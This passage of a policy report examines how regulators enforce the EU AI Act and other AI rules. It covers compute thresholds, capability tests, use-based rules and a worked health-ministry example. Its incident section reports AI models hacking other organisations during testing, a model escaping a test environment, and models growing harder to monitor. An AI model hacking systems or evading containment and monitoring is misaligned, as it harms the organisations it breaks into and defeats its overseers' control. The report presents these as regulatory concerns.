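The first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", went out three weeks after the powers took effect. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies stop people or AI systems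 from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after its public release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, choosing those that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions.

None of the questions Virkkunen described was about training compute. The 10^25 FLOP threshold helps determine which companies have the extra duties, but checking whether a company meets them means examining how it behaves.

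The requests followed a series of incidents in July. According to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and days later Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during testing. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU could recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents.

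It is less clear whether the Act covers incidents such as a model escaping from a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act may not apply, because it regulates models that a provider puts on the EU market, and a company may never have released the model it was testing.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter from three civil-society groups, with signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged the EU to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

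Four months without a fine is not unusual for the Commission. Christoph recounts that after the Digital Services Act began to apply to large platforms in August 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year.

Staffing limits how much the AI Office can enforce. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A 2025 estimate put 11 providers above 10^25 FLOP, which would leave fewer than four people in the unit per provider.

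The European Commission has 71 people in two units, one that writes and enforces the AI rules and one that deals with the most advanced models. It expects to add about 40 posts there in 2027 (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*), which would bring the total to about 110. According to Christoph, the non-profit Pour Demain thinks the EU needs at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and also considers the planned budget inadequate.

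The office also relies on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and the European Commission has invited bids for technical help with safety work, including tests of AI agents.

### Who supervises the fine-tuned models?

The AI Office is responsible for only a minority of fine-tuned models. It supervises an AI system if the same provider made both the system and its underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise almost all other AI systems, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* sets out. The Polish council that fine-tuned a downloaded model to assess housing benefit would therefore answer to a Polish authority.

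By March 2026, only eight of the 27 EU member states had told the Commission which body would act as their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, takes the figure from a European Parliament briefing and concludes that enforcement of the high-risk rules will depend largely on what national regulators can do. If a country has no contact point, companies and members of the public may not know where to send complaints, though it may still have inspectors.

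When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it reminded member states to designate their authorities and give them enough resources. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives member states more time to do this. Christoph notes that uneven enforcement by 27 national data-protection authorities, some short of staff, slowed the EU's privacy law. The central AI Office avoids this problem for the big model providers, but the division of work leaves it unsolved for companies and public bodies that adapt those providers' models.

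### Checking a compute figure

A regulator enforcing a compute threshold usually starts with the developer's own figure and then tries to check it. The letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to check both compute and test results.

Cloud companies' billing records are the most useful. Besides chip-hours, they show how the chips were connected and how much power they drew. Ansari rates these records as usable now, though they do not cover developers who own their machines.

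A regulator can use chip-hours to rule out a breach without trusting anyone's estimate of utilisation. An H100 at its peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Dividing a threshold by that number gives the minimum number of H100-hours needed to reach it.

| Threshold | Fewest H100 hours, at peak speed | H100 hours at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^22 (EU substitute figure for modifiers) | 9,400 | 19,000 |
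| 10^23 | 28,000 | 56,000 |
| 10^25 | 2.8 million | 5.6 million |
| 10^26 | 28 million | 56 million |

A developer that used one million H100 hours can't have reached 10^25 operations. The H100 is about twice as fast in a less precise number format that some developers use, so a cautious inspector would halve the figures in the middle column.

The records are much less useful for proving a breach. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its cloud company's records show nine million H100 hours. If the chips ran at 50% utilisation, they performed 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer should have notified the Commission, but if they ran at 25%, the declaration is correct. The inspector would need the developer's training logs, or the model's size and token count, to tell which is true. The chip-hours might also include failed experiments, which the EU does not count.

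A developer can also split its work among several cloud companies, so that no single company sees the total. Rules requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers would help, and Ansari expects them to be feasible soon. In one proposal Ansari cites, cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and give a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. But somebody would still have to combine the totals from different companies, some of them in other countries.

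Software can also guess from power use and network traffic whether a job is AI training. Researchers have reached 95% accuracy, but only with customers who were not trying to hide anything. If the software is wrong 5% of the time on every kind of job, and 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs are AI training, it will correctly flag 95 of them and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. An inspector would have to check about six flagged jobs for each AI training job found.

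The most direct check would be a tamper-proof counter on each chip. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are designed for finding faults, and anyone with access to the chip's control software can reach them. According to the estimates Ansari collects, chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure version, then another four years to get it into enough data centres. If the work had started in the spring of 2026, the counters would come into wide use sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

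### A country with no large training runs

These checks would not help much in a country whose developers only fine-tune. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A few chips are enough to run it afterwards. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so most governments have none to inspect.

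The records of local developers would show only small jobs. The earlier fine-tune of a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens took eight H100 chips about 12 days, or 2,300 chip-hours, which is about 1/1,200 of the minimum for 10^25 FLOP. Electricity meters wouldn't reveal it either. The eight chips draw up to about 5.6 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three electric kettles, whereas training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. The developer may also have rented the chips abroad, where its own government has no right to the records.

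If a country hosts data centres for foreign companies, its regulator might hold chip records that the AI Office or an American state needs. The regulator could therefore be useful to them even if no local developer ever approaches a threshold.

Other countries' thresholds can still help a small regulator, because they make developers document the base models that its country imports. Anyone can read the training-data summaries that the EU requires and the transparency reports that American state laws require. EU national authorities can also request a provider's technical documentation, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a blog post from the certification firm Nemko Digital, but a regulator in Nairobi has no such right.

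A strong model can fall below a threshold, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models did, and then its developer need not write the report. The documents also describe each model as its original developer released it, before anyone in Nairobi or Hanoi fine-tuned it. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, regulators elsewhere would learn that the model was dangerous, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

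### What testing takes

A regulator that wants to test models needs access to them, chips to run them on, somewhere safe to do it and people who know how.

A small regulator can easily get access to open-weight models but will struggle to get it for closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers, because no law requires them to take part. The EU can demand access because companies would lose a great deal by leaving its market. A country of a few million people has too small a market to make that demand convincingly, but it can download the open-weight models its developers use and order those developers to hand over their fine-tuned versions.

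Renting chips for this purpose is cheap. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights need 13 chips, which fit in two standard eight-chip machines. At the price used earlier, renting both machines for a week would cost less than $5,000. A smaller model, such as one with 70 billion parameters, fits on one machine.

Safety is a bigger problem if the regulator tests hacking skills. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during the company's own tests, and few regulators could build a more secure test environment than Anthropic's. A small regulator would do better to leave those tests to a larger institute, or run them on machines with no internet connection. Tests of biological knowledge are less of a safety problem, but their questions and answers may be dangerous to publish.

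Staff are the main cost. The AI Office has more than 40 people in its safety unit and still pays for outside help. But testing whether a model has lost its safeguards takes fewer specialists than simulating a threat. To repeat the experiment by Hawkins and colleagues in a local language, the regulator would give 440 harmful requests to both the base model and the fine-tuned one and have people read the 880 answers. At two minutes an answer, three readers working independently would need about 29 hours each, or 88 in total. In the Korean study, automatic judges agreed with people too rarely to replace them, and the same may be true of other languages with little digital text. A regulator that employs native speakers therefore has an advantage over a better-funded institute abroad.

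International cooperation can provide the test questions and methods. Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the EU all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is working on common methods for testing and documentation, according to Christoph. Kenya and Singapore are also members. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise in which members tested models in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. A small regulator can use shared tests instead of writing its own, but its staff still have to run them on models that local organisations have fine-tuned.

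### What rules on use take

Most countries already have people who can enforce rules on how AI is used. Medicines agencies inspect hospitals' suppliers, bank supervisors can demand a bank's records, and labour inspectors visit employers. They can recognise a wrong dose or an unfair dismissal. They may not know how to test a language model, so a few technical staff shared among several agencies would probably be more useful than a separate AI inspector in each.

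An inspector first needs a list of the systems in use. The EU will get part of one from its impact assessments. From 2 December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, must assess how a system could affect people's rights before using it and send the results to the national authority. Uuk reports that the Commission published a draft template in November, is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and plans to turn it into an automated online form. A smaller country could copy the form, but an organisation that doesn't realise its system is high-risk won't fill it in.

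An audit then checks whether the system does what the organisation claims. The inspector reads the description of the system's purpose, compares the model's advice with the final decisions in a sample of past cases, and runs new test cases. This requires the organisation to log each question and answer, along with the model version that gave the answer, because a model retrained every month may no longer make a mistake reported months earlier.

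Complaints cost the regulator less but show only part of the problem. If a benefits system wrongly refuses 1% of 100,000 applications a year, 1,000 people lose money. If one in 20 of them complains, the regulator receives 50 complaints that look much like those about human errors. It will see a pattern only if the complaint form records whether an AI system was involved, and the applicant may not know. The AI Office has tools for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, but its public complaint tool covers only the systems it supervises. A complaint about a city council's fine-tuned model has to go to a national authority.

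Incident reports depend on someone noticing that something has gone wrong and connecting it to the model. A company whose agent breaks into a computer system will usually find evidence in its logs, but a nurse who follows slightly wrong advice from a model may never learn it was wrong.

### The five triggers compared

| Trigger | Information needed | Who holds it | Skills required | Does it catch a local fine-tune? | Main way it fails |
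|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chip-hours and utilisation, or model size and token count | The developer and its cloud company, often abroad | Basic arithmetic; engineers to settle disputed figures | Almost never | The fine-tune uses thousands of times too little compute |
| Capability | Test results for the base model and the fine-tuned one | Nobody, until someone runs the tests | Testers, subject specialists and native speakers | Yes, if the regulator tests in the right language | The tests miss the danger, or chance hides it |
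| Use | The system's purpose, its logs, complaints and incidents | The organisation that uses it | Sector inspectors with some technical help | Yes, if the use is on the list | The organisation does not recognise or declare the use; models with no stated purpose escape |
| Reach | Number of users | The company that hosts the model | Data analysis | Only if it becomes popular | Nobody can count the users of downloaded copies |
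| Developer size | Revenue or AI spending | The developer, its auditors and tax authorities | Accountants | Only if a large company did the fine-tuning | Small organisations can fine-tune strong models |

Developer size is the easiest of the five to check because companies already file accounts, but the regulator learns nothing about the model from them. Reach is harder to check because the regulator needs hosts to report it, and a small country may have no legal power to make them.

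### A health ministry's assistant

Suppose the health ministry of a non-EU country of 15 million people wants to help nurses in 1,200 rural clinics. It downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters that a foreign company pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. It fine-tunes the model with three passes over 200 million tokens of treatment guidelines and translated medical questions in the national language. Nurses then ask the model about symptoms, doses and when to send a patient to hospital.

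**Compute.** The fine-tuning takes

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (200 × 10^6) × 3 = 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP,

which is about 40,000 times less than 10^25. Eight H100 chips would finish in about 18 hours, for roughly $250. The base model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it is also below 10^25 and 10^26, and its developer did not have to write a safety report for the EU or for any American state. If the developer offers the model in the EU, the ministry can read the public summary of its training data, which might show whether the developer used much text in the national language. No compute threshold gives the country's regulator any reason to look at the assistant.

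**Capability.** A trigger based on dangerous skills, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, would depend almost entirely on the base model, because the ministry added little beyond treatment guidelines. Comparing the safeguards of the base and fine-tuned models is more likely to reveal a difference. Suppose the regulator gives both models the 440 harmful requests in the national language, and the share of unsafe answers rises from 5% to 18%, about the increase that the classifier measured in Korean. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so a 13-point rise is far too large to be chance. The ministry could then add examples of refusals to its training data and repeat the test.

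That test would not show whether the assistant recommends the right dose. For that, the regulator needs medical questions written by people who know the clinics. Suppose doctors check 300 answers and find no dangerous mistakes. If the true rate were 1%, they would still find none about 5% of the time, so they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. If each clinic asks ten questions a day, the assistant gives 12,000 answers daily, and a 1% rate would mean 120 dangerous ones. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the doctors would have to check about 3,000 answers and again find no dangerous mistakes. At five minutes each, this would take 250 hours, and they might have to do it again whenever the ministry retrains the model.

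A rule on medical uses covers the assistant from the first day, however little compute the ministry used, and lets the regulator act on what happens in the clinics. Suppose a nurse reports that the assistant recommended an adult dose for a small child. The regulator searches the logs for similar questions from other clinics to find patients who need help, then puts the same question to the base model and the fine-tuned one. If only the fine-tuned model gets the dose wrong, a mistake in the ministry's translated data is a likely cause, and the regulator can order the ministry to go back to an earlier version while it corrects the data. This requires logs, a pharmacist and someone who can run both models.

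However, the regulator may answer to the health minister, whose own ministry built the assistant. An inspector who reports a serious fault would embarrass the person who sets the inspectors' budget. The country could give the job to a body outside the ministry, such as the national audit office or the data-protection authority, with doctors on loan. The original developer is unlikely to be much help, because it has no contract with the ministry and the regulator has no power over it.

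The ministry can measure the assistant's reach exactly because it runs the service. With three nurses in each clinic, the assistant has 3,600 users. That is fewer than the 10,000 business users in the EU's criterion and far below a threshold of a tenth of the population, or 1.5 million people. But the nurses ask about 12,000 questions a day, more than four million a year, so the advice affects far more patients than the number of users suggests. If the ministry later offered the assistant to the public as a phone app and two million people signed up, it would pass the population threshold, but only after nurses had relied on it for months.

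A rule based on developer size would not apply to the ministry, which has no sales revenue and whose $250 training run is far below $1 billion in AI spending. It might apply to the company that pretrained the base model, if that company spends enough and its own government has such a rule. The company would then have to report dangerous abilities it found in its models. The ministry could use those reports when choosing a model to download, but they would not show how its own fine-tuning had changed the model.
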